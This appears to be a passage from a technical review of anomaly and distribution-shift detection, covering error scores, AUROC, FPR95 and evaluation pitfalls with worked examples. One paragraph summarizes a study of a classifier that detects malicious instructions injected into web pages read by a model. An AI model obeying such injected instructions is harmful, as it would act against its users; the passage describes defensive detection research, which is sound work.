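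Some filters use the deviation to adjust their own parameters. The filter in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) multiplies its noise variances by a factor between 0.5 and 2 when the average drifts from its expected value. All three shifted domains in the running example fall within that range, so such a filter could adapt to any of them and return its score to normal.

In fault detection, it can make sense to ignore small errors. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) fits a Gaussian to each channel's errors during training. Scoring by negative log density would treat very well predicted points as anomalies, so the study uses −log(1 − F), where F is the fitted probability of a smaller error. This score rises steadily with the error. On four of seven data sets, the choice of scoring function mattered more than the choice of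 model. For one model on water-treatment data, changing only the scoring function raised the F-score, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed events, from about 0.1 to 0.6. The best scoring functions updated their means and variances during operation, which suits short faults in a slowly changing plant but not lasting domain shifts.

A score can also compare variances directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, define as the average log ratio of two densities under the new distribution, measures how far apart the distributions are. For two Gaussians with mean 0 and a variance ratio of r, it is

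K = ½ (r − 1 − ln r)

The divergence K is zero when r is 1 and positive when r is higher or lower. Per dimension, K is 0.047 in the distant domain and about 0.0006 in both the close domain and the simpler one. The monitor computes the score by estimating r in each dimension from a window of recent errors, then adding up K over all 64 dimensions.

The main advantage is that opposite changes no longer cancel. If half the variances rise to 1.5 and the other half fall to 0.5, Q still averages 64, but the divergences add up to 4.6. Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024) simulated such a case in *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*. A tracked object stopped accelerating randomly along its path, while the variance of its sideways acceleration doubled. The average normalized innovation squared barely changed. They therefore also calculated the largest and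 smallest eigenvalues of the standardized errors' covariance matrix, which are the variances in the directions where the errors vary most and least. The largest eigenvalue rose and the smallest fell almost immediately.

Flexible scores are noisier, however. In the training domain, estimation noise alone produces an average total divergence of 0.16 over a 200-step window, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The close domain raises the average to 0.20, a change of 1.4 standard deviations. The average of Q over the same 200 steps changes by four standard deviations, because Q pools all the dimensions and they have all shifted the same way. Eigenvalues are even noisier in high dimensions. Forsling and colleagues' example had two dimensions, but in 64 dimensions a 200-step window produces eigenvalues from about 0.2 to 2.4 when nothing has changed.

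### Shifts in only a few dimensions

When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the model car's wheels, averaging the errors hid a clear peak in one variable. Q also dilutes such shifts. If typical errors triple in two of the 64 dimensions, making their variance nine times larger, Q rises on average from 64 to 80, an increase of only 1.4 standard deviations.

The alternative is to use the largest absolute standardized error as the score. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) does this because an anomaly may affect a single sensor. It standardizes each error using the median and interquartile range, which a few extreme values hardly affect. *Prospective Multi-Graph Cohesion for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same score, whereas *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) averages over channels.

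The maximum requires a higher threshold because any of the 64 errors can exceed it by chance at each step. In a single dimension, 5% of standardized errors exceed 1.96 in absolute value. In the training domain of the running example, at least one of the 64 does so on 96% of steps. Raising the threshold to 3.35 brings false alarms back to 5%.

The table compares the two scores at a 5% false-alarm rate. For the last row, each score uses squared errors averaged over 50 steps.

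| Shift | Steps | Alarms from the sum | Alarms from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 variances × 1.5 | 1 | 76% | 33% |
| All 64 variances × 1.05 | 1 | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| Two variances × 9 | 1 | 35% | 48% |
| Two variances × 2 | 50 | 35% | 92% |

On a single step, the maximum is only modestly better than the sum, because even a dimension with a much larger variance often produces a small error. With 50 steps, the variance estimates are accurate enough for the two unusual dimensions to stand out in the maximum, while the sum still dilutes them among the other 62.

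According to *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), the maximum works better when a change affects far fewer than √d of d data streams, and the sum works better when it affects more. For 64 dimensions, √d is 8, but the rule comes from theory for very large numbers of streams and doesn't set an exact boundary.

Since the number of affected dimensions is usually unknown, a monitor can calculate both the sum and the maximum. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (Zhao and Feng, 2026) combines a sum and a maximum by turning each into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if nothing has changed. It then averages the transformed values tan[π(½ − p)]. If the sum gives a p-value of 0.4 and the maximum gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.002. A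 strong signal from either score therefore still produces a low combined p-value, though roughly double that score's own. The paper's statistics compare the ranks of data before and after a possible change, but the combination would work the same way for error scores.

### Two recent designs

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these choices in a monitor for a robotic crane. A world model, trained entirely in simulation, forecasts the crane's next state and a standard deviation for each dimension. The monitor divides each absolute error by the predicted standard deviation and averages the results over 20 steps, or one second. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance between these averages and those from normal runs of the real crane.

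Comparing the averages with those from normal runs corrects for a constant bias in the predicted uncertainty. If the model always predicts standard deviations twice as large as they should be, the current averages and the reference are both halved, and the distance stays the same. Uncertainty that rises only during a fault would still lower the score. The distance also increases when averages are unusually low, as well as when they are unusually high.

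Beddow and colleagues tested the parts of this design on 240 crane runs, 160 of which included a blow to the load or a weakened motor. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and uses "precision" in the classification sense. A random signal scored 0.17. Dividing by the predicted standard deviation raised one version of the error score from 0.88 to 0.90 with accurate motion capture, and from 0.55 to 0.59 with noisier camera data. For these faults, at least, this weighting improved detection overall, even if it suppressed some alarms.

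They also compared distance measures, this time together with a second signal, the model's running estimate of properties such as motor strength:

| Distance from the reference | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Each dimension divided by its standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Full covariance (Mahalanobis) | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from weighting each dimension, and very little from the correlations. Dilution can also occur between signals. With cameras only, adding the two signals scored 0.66, while raising an alarm when either one exceeded its own threshold scored 0.77.

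The world model always uses the crane's normal motor strength and load. When Beddow and colleagues gave it the running estimate instead, the error score with motion capture fell from 0.90 to 0.81, presumably because the forecasts adapted to the fault.

Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*, use a simpler score for a different kind of change. They simulate a one-kilometer cable with ten strain sensors and forecast the measurements with a Kalman filter based on the physics of the cable. The monitor averages the signed errors over the last M steps before squaring them:

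T = M · ēᵀ V⁻¹ ē

Here ē is the vector of average errors and V is the covariance the filter predicts. In normal operation, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and an alarm threshold of 25 gives a false-alarm probability of about 0.005. A steady force on the middle of the cable for five seconds pushed T well above the threshold, and T had further peaks while the cable was still swinging afterwards. The test did not use a real cable or compare T with another detector.

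Because positive and negative errors cancel in the average, T is very sensitive to a lasting bias. Suppose every error in the running example gains a bias of 0.1 standard deviations. Over 100 steps, T rises by 5.7 standard deviations, whereas the average of Q rises by only 0.6. For a change in variance, the average of Q is the more sensitive of the two. In the distant domain, T has the same average, 96, and the same spread whether the window has one step or a thousand, so a longer window doesn't help. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) likewise states that statistics built on cumulative sums of the data are generally less effective for changes in variance. The crane monitor avoids this problem by taking absolute values before it averages.

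## Measuring AUROC between training and shifted domains

The share of steps that a score such as Q flags depends on the threshold in both the training and shifted domains, which makes it hard to compare two detectors or two domains. Most studies therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD items that a detector flags against the share of in-distribution items that it wrongly flags, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold, and it has since become the standard measure.

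### A ranking probability

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random in-distribution item, with ties counted as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain this for medical images, where it is the probability that a reader rates a diseased patient's scan as more suspicious than a healthy patient's. This holds for any distribution of scores. The estimate comes from comparing every OOD item with every in-distribution item and averaging the results, where each comparison counts as 1 if the OOD item scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise.

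Suppose five steps from the training domain have Q scores of 52, 58, 63, 70 and 79, and five steps from a shifted domain have 61, 70, 92, 99 and 113.

| Shifted score | Training scores below it | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 99 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 113 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The points add up to 20.5 out of 25 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.82. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the highest score were 1,000 instead of 113, or if every score were divided by 64 or replaced by its logarithm. A detector with a badly chosen threshold can therefore still have a high AUROC.

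An AUROC of 1 means that every shifted item scores above every training item. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, shifted items tend to score lower than training items, so they look more normal than the training data. Multiplying all the scores by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.82 into 0.18.

The AUROC can be 0.5 even when the two sets of scores have different distributions. If half of the shifted items scored below all the training items and the other half scored above them, the AUROC would be 0.5, yet a two-sided test could detect every shifted item.

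### Setting up a fair comparison

In the running example, the domains differ only in their error variance. Real recordings can differ in many other ways, and a fair test has to keep as many of these equal as possible.

The in-distribution items should be held-out data that was not used to train the model or compute the reference statistics. Models usually predict their training data better than new data from the same source. If the error variance were 5% lower on the training data than on new data from the same domain, Q would separate the two with an AUROC of about 0.58, even though the domain had not shifted. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid this problem by taking their in-distribution items from test sets.

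Windows from both domains should also contain the same number of steps, because shorter windows have more estimation noise. In the training domain of the running example, this noise gives the total divergence (the score that compares variances directly) an average of 0.16 over 200 steps and 0.32 over 100 steps. Comparing 100-step windows with 200-step windows would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.99 even without a shift.

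The direction of the score has to be fixed before the test, because reversing the score whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5 makes a useless detector look slightly useful. With 20 items per domain, a detector that scores at random would average an AUROC of about 0.57 if its score were reversed this way. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, fix the direction, the groups, the labels and any calibration in advance.

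The same applies to the window length, the momentum and the choice between a sum and a maximum. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), which covers early warnings of abrupt changes, reports that choosing the window length and score variant on the test data, separately for each data set, raised the average AUROC by up to 0.045 compared with choosing them on other episodes.

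### The running example

In a shifted domain, Q follows the same chi-square distribution as in the training domain, multiplied by r. If X and Y are two independent chi-square variables with 64 degrees of freedom, then

AUROC = P(rX > Y) = P(Y/X < r)

The ratio Y/X follows an F distribution with 64 and 64 degrees of freedom, so the AUROC is the probability that this ratio is below r. The distribution's median is 1, so the AUROC is 0.5 when nothing has changed (r = 1).

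| Domain | Variance ratio r | AUROC for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.50 |
| Distant | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Close | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Close and simpler | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Detection works well in the distant domain mostly because the score adds up 64 independent errors. With only one dimension, the same 50% increase in variance would give an AUROC of 0.56. Errors that are correlated between dimensions contain less information than independent ones, so a real model with 64 outputs would usually have a lower AUROC than the table shows.

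In the close domain, a shifted step scores higher than a training step in 58% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest, as a debatable rule of thumb, that an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6 is a failure and one above 0.9 is excellent. The simpler domain's AUROC is about as far below chance as the close domain's is above it, so its steps score lower than training steps more often than not. Reversing the score would raise the simpler domain's AUROC to 0.58 but lower the distant domain's from 0.95 to 0.05.

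These values are for single steps. Pooling many steps into one score can raise the close domain's AUROC considerably, so a reported AUROC means little without the window length.

### Sampling error

An AUROC from a finite test is only an estimate. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. If A is the AUROC, with n₁ items from the shifted domain and n₀ from the training domain, then

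SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(p₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(p₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that two random shifted items both score above one random training item, and p₂ is the probability that one random shifted item scores above both of two random training items. If the data aren't available yet, p₁ = A/(2 − A) and p₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) are usually good approximations, because the shape of the distributions has very little effect on the standard error, which depends mainly on A and the sample sizes.

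For A = 0.58 and 100 items per domain, p₁ is 0.408 and p₂ is 0.426, which gives a standard error of 0.040. The 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.66, so the test can barely distinguish the close domain from no shift. It would find a significant difference only about half the time, and raising that rate to 80% would take around 220 independent items per domain. The distant domain is much easier to distinguish because its AUROC is far from chance and its standard error is below 0.02.

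Comparing two detectors usually needs more data than comparing one with chance. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 normal and 176 abnormal cases per detector to have an 80% probability of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. This assumes each detector is tested on separate cases. Testing both on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive but requires a different formula.

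All of these calculations require independent items. A monitor that slides a 200-step window one step at a time over a 2,000-step recording produces 1,801 scores, but only ten windows fit in the recording without overlapping. Near chance, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.01 with 1,801 scores per domain. Using ten scores instead gives 0.13, which is much closer to the real uncertainty.

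*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured this effect for the accuracy of classifiers that recognize human activities from motion sensors. Overlapping the windows by 75% produced nearly four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations where two classifiers were equally accurate, a standard test at the 5% level found a difference in 5.4% of cases without overlap and 16.9% with it. Correcting for the correlation between neighboring windows reduced the 16.9% to 7.2%.

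That correction supports conclusions only about the people already in the recordings. When Shi and colleagues tested which classifier would be better for new people, the test that treated windows as independent wrongly found a difference in 72.4% of cases. Using one average per person reduced this to 5.5%. A similar problem arises in OOD detection if each domain has only one or two recordings, because thousands of windows can provide strong evidence that the recordings differ without showing that the domains do.

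A common solution is to resample whole recordings. The researcher draws recordings at random with replacement, keeps all the windows from each, recalculates the AUROC and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) resamples patients in the same way, keeping each patient's images together. It cites Obuchowski, who extended AUROC statistics to grouped data and showed that tests that ignore the correlation within patients find differences too often.

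### Averages and mixtures of domains

If a study tests one distant and one close domain from the running example, the average AUROC is 0.76. With four distant domains and one close one, it rises to 0.87. Neither average matches the AUROC of any domain tested, and the second would hide the near failure in the close domain. Pooling all the shifted data into one test set has the same effect, because each domain then contributes in proportion to its number of items.

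Image benchmarks often contain more data sets far from the training data than close to it. *CORE* (2026) reports results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and tested on two near-OOD and six far-OOD data sets. A detector based on nearest neighbors has an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.782 for Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which uses the probability of the classifier's top answer. On CIFAR-10, one of the near-OOD data sets, the baseline scores higher, with 0.787 compared with 0.771. Choosing the detector with the higher average would therefore give slightly worse results on data like CIFAR-10.

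*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar result on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Its new score improves detection a lot on far-OOD data, especially images of textures, but consistently worsens it on SSB-hard, a near-OOD data set. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports results separately for near, far, extreme and synthetic data, instead of the usual two groups. Its extreme group includes handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet.

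Mixing conditions within a domain can also lower AUROC. Suppose the robot forecasts 64 quantities with an error variance of 0.5 on smooth floors and 1.5 on gravel, and a fault multiplies both variances by 1.5. On either surface alone, Q detects the fault with an AUROC of 0.95. If the normal and faulty data are each split equally between the two surfaces, the pooled AUROC drops to 0.72, because a faulty robot on a smooth floor makes smaller errors than a normal robot on gravel.

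The pooled AUROC also depends on where the faulty robot drove. If the normal data remain equally split, the AUROC for the same fault is 0.97 when all the faulty data come from gravel but 0.47 when they all come from smooth floors. Dividing the squared errors by an accurate predicted variance for each surface would restore the AUROC to 0.95 in every case.

Movahhedrad and colleagues show that such mixtures can reverse a comparison between two scores. They examined 35 scores that estimate a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 of its answers to questions from four tasks. In the data reserved for confirmation, they found 66 comparisons in which one score was better on every task but worse on some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting the scores so that each had the same distribution on every task removed all 66 reversals. Reporting the AUROC for each task is still useful, but those values do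 not determine which score would be better on a mixture.

### Length, format and dataset identity

A high AUROC shows that the scores separate two data sets, but it does not show why. Their inputs may differ in length, file format, camera or collection method, and a detector can respond to any of these differences.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a different detection task. They trained a simple classifier to detect malicious instructions in web pages, using the internal activations of a model that reads the pages. When the instructions appeared in a visible banner, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the text with random characters but kept the banner's position, size, font and color. The classifier could not reliably distinguish malicious banners from these meaningless ones, so the high AUROC may have come largely from the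 presence of a banner. However, the test used only 20 trajectories, so the classifier might still have a moderate ability to tell them apart.

Another test used instructions inserted into the page's text. A baseline with four numbers, including the change in the length of the model's input, separated clean from attacked pages perfectly, so the test could be solved without reading the instructions. The classifier that used the model's activations reached only 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text attack. The baseline wouldn't work as a detector in practice, because the length change was available only when each attacked page had a clean copy.

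For prediction errors, the equivalent check is to calculate the AUROC of simple properties such as passage length, sampling rate or the number of missing values. If one of them separates the domains as well as the error score does, the test needs better-matched data. Another check is to calculate the AUROC between two sets of recordings from the training domain, made on different days or with different sensors. A value well away from 0.5 would show how much of the apparent shift comes from the recording conditions.

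The problem gets worse if researchers fit the detector to examples of the shifted data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared two ways of testing such detectors. The usual way is to fit the detector to half of an OOD data set and test it on the other half, while the stricter way is to test it on an OOD data set after fitting it to different ones.

| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
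|---|---|---|
| Score with no fitting to OOD data | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Linear detector, usual test | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Linear detector, stricter test | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting made detection worse on unfamiliar data sets, although it had appeared to help greatly. The detector had largely learned to recognize particular data sets. Lee and Kang did not find inflated results when they chose a single constant using a separate validation data set. An error monitor with frozen reference statistics and few settings can therefore learn little about a data set's identity, as long as nobody chooses those settings using the shifted test domain.

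### Scores that drift with time

Prediction errors often change during a task even if nothing is wrong. A robot may move quickly at the start and slowly at the end, or a lander's surroundings may change as it approaches the ground. If the shifted data come mostly from later steps, a detector can appear to detect the shift when its scores only reflect the time step.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, encountered this with language-model agents trained to predict whether their current attempt would succeed. In three simulated environments, the agents' stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the agents' confidence in the first two environments. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities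 could explain, the AUROCs fell to 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The agents had therefore learned something beyond step number and output length, but less than the original AUROCs suggest.

OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite by Mittag and colleagues, includes a direct check for whether a detector's scores drift during a run even without a fault. Its simulated lunar lander runs for up to 500 steps, and each fault begins at step 166. A simple evaluation compares scores after the fault begins with scores before it in the same run. The null test applies the same labels, split at step 166, to runs without a fault. A detector whose scores don't drift should get an AUROC of about 0.5.

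Most of the eight detectors did not have an AUROC near 0.5 on these normal runs. The one that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge scored 0.812. Five others, including the one based on prediction errors, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The remaining two scored below 0.5 (0.457 and 0.376), so the simple evaluation would tend to underestimate them.

One correction is to subtract the null AUROC and add 0.5. Mittag and colleagues report this only as a diagnostic and prefer their matched-time AUROC. For each faulty run, they simulate a normal run with the same random seed. The scores after step 166 in the faulty run are the OOD items, and the scores from the same steps of the normal run are the in-distribution items. They calculate an AUROC for each pair of runs, average the results and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

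The trajectory-divergence detector averaged an AUROC of 0.901 in the simple evaluation but only 0.539 with matched times, so nearly all of its apparent success came from drift. The prediction-error detector's AUROC fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Subtracting its null AUROC would have reduced its score to below 0.8, so subtraction can lower a detector's score more than matching does.

Matching gives both sides the same mix of early and late steps, but still compares early steps with late ones within each pair of runs. If normal scores vary a lot over time, this can hide a real shift, just as pooling the two floor surfaces does. Hathidara's strictest measure compares scores only at the same step number, which removes this problem but leaves fewer comparisons.

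Both methods need data from comparable points in time. A simulator can repeat a run without the fault. A real robot can't repeat a drive exactly, but it could still compare scores from the same stage of a task, such as lifting a load. A faulty lander also soon follows a different path from the normal one, so the matched-time AUROC partly measures how well a detector recognizes the consequences of the fault, not just the fault itself.

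### Rare shifts and false alarms

AUROC gives the same result whether shifted data are common or rare. This makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many alarms will be correct. Hanley and McNeil likewise note that AUROC measures the ability to discriminate between medical images, but that a test's practical value also depends on how common the disease is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

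Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps come from the distant domain, where the AUROC is 0.95. With a threshold of 83.7, the monitor flags 76 of these shifted steps and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 13% of its alarms are correct. A higher threshold raises that share but misses more of the shifted steps.

| Threshold on Q | Shifted steps flagged | Normal steps flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 steps is shifted | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is shifted |
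|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.9 | 95% | 29% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 83.7 | 76% | 5% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 97.5 | 44% | 0.45% | 50% | 9% |
| 104.8 | 29% | 0.1% | 74% | 22% |

In the close domain, a threshold of 83.7 flags about 9 of the 100 shifted steps and raises the same 495 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of alarms are correct, which is not much better than choosing steps at random. A 5% false-alarm rate can also be too high for a fast system, since a monitor that checks 20 steps per second would raise one false alarm per second on average.

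The first row of the table shows another common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). This is the share of in-distribution items that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD items. Lower is better, and an uninformative detector gets 95%. For one step, FPR95 is 29% in the distant domain, 92% in the close domain and 97% in the simpler one.

Papers define FPR95 differently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses the definition above. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution items as the positive class, so its threshold accepts 95% of them, and its FPR95 is the share of OOD items it also accepts. In the distant domain, this gives 24% instead of 29%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the direction of the score changes along with the positive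 class. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD items detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

*What Information Matters?* (2026) says AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD items are rare, and also reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). "Precision" here means the share of items flagged as OOD that really are OOD. A random detector's AUPR is about equal to the share of OOD items in the test, so AUPR results from tests with different shares aren't directly comparable.

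Hendrycks and Gimpel report both measures for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text. On Twitter posts, its AUROC was 0.80 and its AUPR was 0.41, compared with an AUPR of 0.077 for random scores. On blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, its AUROC was 0.61 and its AUPR was 0.30, compared with 0.14 for random scores. The AUPR was therefore about five times the chance level on Twitter but only about twice the chance level on blogs.

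Neither area measures how soon a detector raises an alarm. Despite its high AUROC, the prediction-error detector in OOD-RL-Bench took an average of 272 steps to raise one. Runs with no alarm were counted as 334 steps, the maximum. The alarm threshold was the highest score the detector had given to any held-out normal step.

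## Test results for distant and close domains

No published test seems to follow the running example exactly by keeping a running error variance for each dimension, comparing it with a frozen reference, and reporting the AUROC for both distant and close domains. Wong's precision tracker uses the right arithmetic, but Wong tested it only for routing. The evidence therefore comes from related signals, such as total squared error, perplexity and a model's predicted variance.

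Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their residual energy is essentially Q with the correlations included, summed over several steps of a frozen world model. They grouped the shifts in seven settings by strength, and in the weakest group of each setting, residual energy had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60. On the strongest shifts, almost any statistic separated the data. The range for weak shifts is similar to the single-step AUROCs of the two close domains in the running example, 0.42 and 0.58. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the range depends on how weak the weakest shifts are. But the results show that an actual world model can produce AUROCs this close to chance.

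### Perplexity on text from other sources

*AP-OOD* tests Pythia-160M on existing passages, so the model's perplexity measures how badly it predicted the text. The in-distribution text comes from the Pile. The shifted domains are posts from Twitter and the forum 4chan, articles about long COVID, clinical records, and annual reports that public companies filed between 1993 and 2020.

| Shifted domain | AUROC | Passages flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate | Equivalent variance ratio |
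|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.99 | 97% | 1.84 |
| Long-COVID articles | 0.90 | 31% | 1.37 |
| Clinical records | 0.86 | 35% | 1.31 |
| 4chan | 0.65 | 27% | 1.10 |
| Company reports | 0.48 | 13% | 0.99 |

The last column gives the variance ratio at which Q would reach each AUROC from a single step in the running example. By this measure, Twitter is further from the training data than the example's distant domain, whose ratio is 1.5, and 4chan is only slightly further than the close domain.

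The company reports have an AUROC just below chance, yet the detector flags 13% of them, compared with 5% of Pile text. Their perplexities must therefore vary more than the Pile's. Some reports have very high perplexity, while many others have lower perplexity than usual, perhaps because companies reuse standard wording from year to year. These two groups largely cancel out in the AUROC, so it stays close to chance.

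Ranking the domains by perplexity and then concluding that perplexity detects the distant ones best would be circular. A second measure of distance avoids this problem, and it agrees with perplexity about Twitter but not about which domain is closest. *AP-OOD* also averages the model's internal representations of a passage and calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the training average. This gives an AUROC of 0.98 for Twitter, about 0.76 for both the clinical records and the COVID articles, 0.55 for the company reports and 0.35 for 4chan. 4chan is the closest domain by this measure, and its posts are usually closer to the training average than Pile text is.

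### Summaries, translations and code

*AP-OOD* also tests perplexity on models that write summaries or translations. The score is the perplexity of the model's own output, not of observed text, so it measures the model's uncertainty about what it wrote. This makes it further from a prediction error than the Pythia results are.

The summarization model, PEGASUS, was trained on BBC news articles. Perplexity separated these from Reddit posts with an AUROC of 0.83 and from summaries of casual dialogues with 0.78. The AUROC was much lower for other news, at 0.53 for a collection from 38 publications and 0.42 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. *AP-OOD* mentions an earlier finding that a model trained on BBC articles often summarizes CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The model may assign a stock sentence like this a very high probability, which would give a useless summary low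 perplexity.

For a model that translates English into French, the AUROC was 0.91 on both software texts and film subtitles. It was between 0.72 and 0.73 on medical texts, the Koran and two sets of online news discussions, but only 0.59 on news articles and 0.45 on legal texts. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for summaries. *AP-OOD* explains the difference by the number of acceptable answers. A sentence usually has few good translations, so a model should be fairly certain on familiar text. An article has many good summaries, which makes the model uncertain even on BBC news.

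The type of change also affects detection in models of computer code. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), the average surprise of a code sequence detected a change of programming language with an AUROC of 0.99. For code from a different period, the best signal, a distance between internal representations, reached only 0.68. The paper describes the surprise result as an offline diagnostic, so it does not show that a running system could use this score. It also found that how easily a shift can be detected does not reliably indicate how much it reduces the model's performance.

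### Changes of style and topic: a result from 2021

No single signal works for every kind of text shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English data sets. One used the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on the in-distribution text. The other used a classifier's confidence, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. Twelve pairs differed mainly in style or genre, a "background shift" in the paper's terms. The other two differed in topic, because the shifted text belonged to classes missing from the training data.

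| Training data | Shifted data | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Style | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Style | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Topic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes | Topic | 0.75 | 0.89 |

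Perplexity detected out-of-distribution inputs better on 11 of the 12 style pairs, and classifier confidence did better on both topic pairs. A classifier uses only the words that help it choose a label, so most changes of style may not affect its confidence. A language model predicts every word, and a new topic changes only some of them.

Distance can also depend on the direction of the shift. SNLI and MNLI are both collections of sentence pairs, but MNLI covers more genres. A model trained on SNLI detected MNLI with an AUROC of 0.97, whereas a model trained on MNLI detected SNLI with an AUROC of only 0.76. Narrow data may fall within the range of broader training data. This may be one reason several domains are hard to distinguish from the Pile.

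The study's most serious failures came from small edits to MNLI. Adding the phrase "and true is true" to one sentence of each pair gave perplexity an AUROC of 0.42, and adding it five times to the other sentence gave 0.20. For pairs in which one sentence repeated the other except for an antonym, the AUROC was 0.045. Repeated words are easy to predict, so these texts had much lower perplexity than normal ones. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of the antonym pairs detected them with an AUROC of 0.97. Reversing the perplexity score would also have worked on these pairs, giving 0.955, but it would have ruined detection of the business reviews.

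### The predicted variance of a router

*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) detects OOD inputs using the variance of routing scores rather than of prediction errors. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router uses these scores to choose the experts for each token. A standard router gives every expert a fixed score. In the paper's main version, a small additional network instead predicts a mean and a covariance matrix for the scores, and the detector adds up the predicted variances. This sum measures the model's uncertainty about where to send a token, and the model can calculate it without observing an outcome.

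The tests used Granite, a model with three billion parameters, trained on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense and elementary science. The close domains are the easy and hard parts of ARC, another set of science questions. The distant domains are medical and legal questions.

| Signal | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard router, entropy | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
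| Dropout, variance of the scores | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New router, predicted variance | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its choice over the experts. Dropout switches off random parts of the router each time the calculation is repeated, and the variance across these repeats measures how much the scores depend on those parts.

Compared with the standard router's entropy, predicted variance raised the average AUROC by 0.16 in the distant domains but only 0.04 in the close ones. It made no difference on the easy ARC questions. The better signal therefore mostly improved detection where it was already easier. Li and Wicker credit the gain partly to correlations between experts. However, the signal sums the variances and omits the covariances, so correlations can affect it only indirectly, through the router's training.

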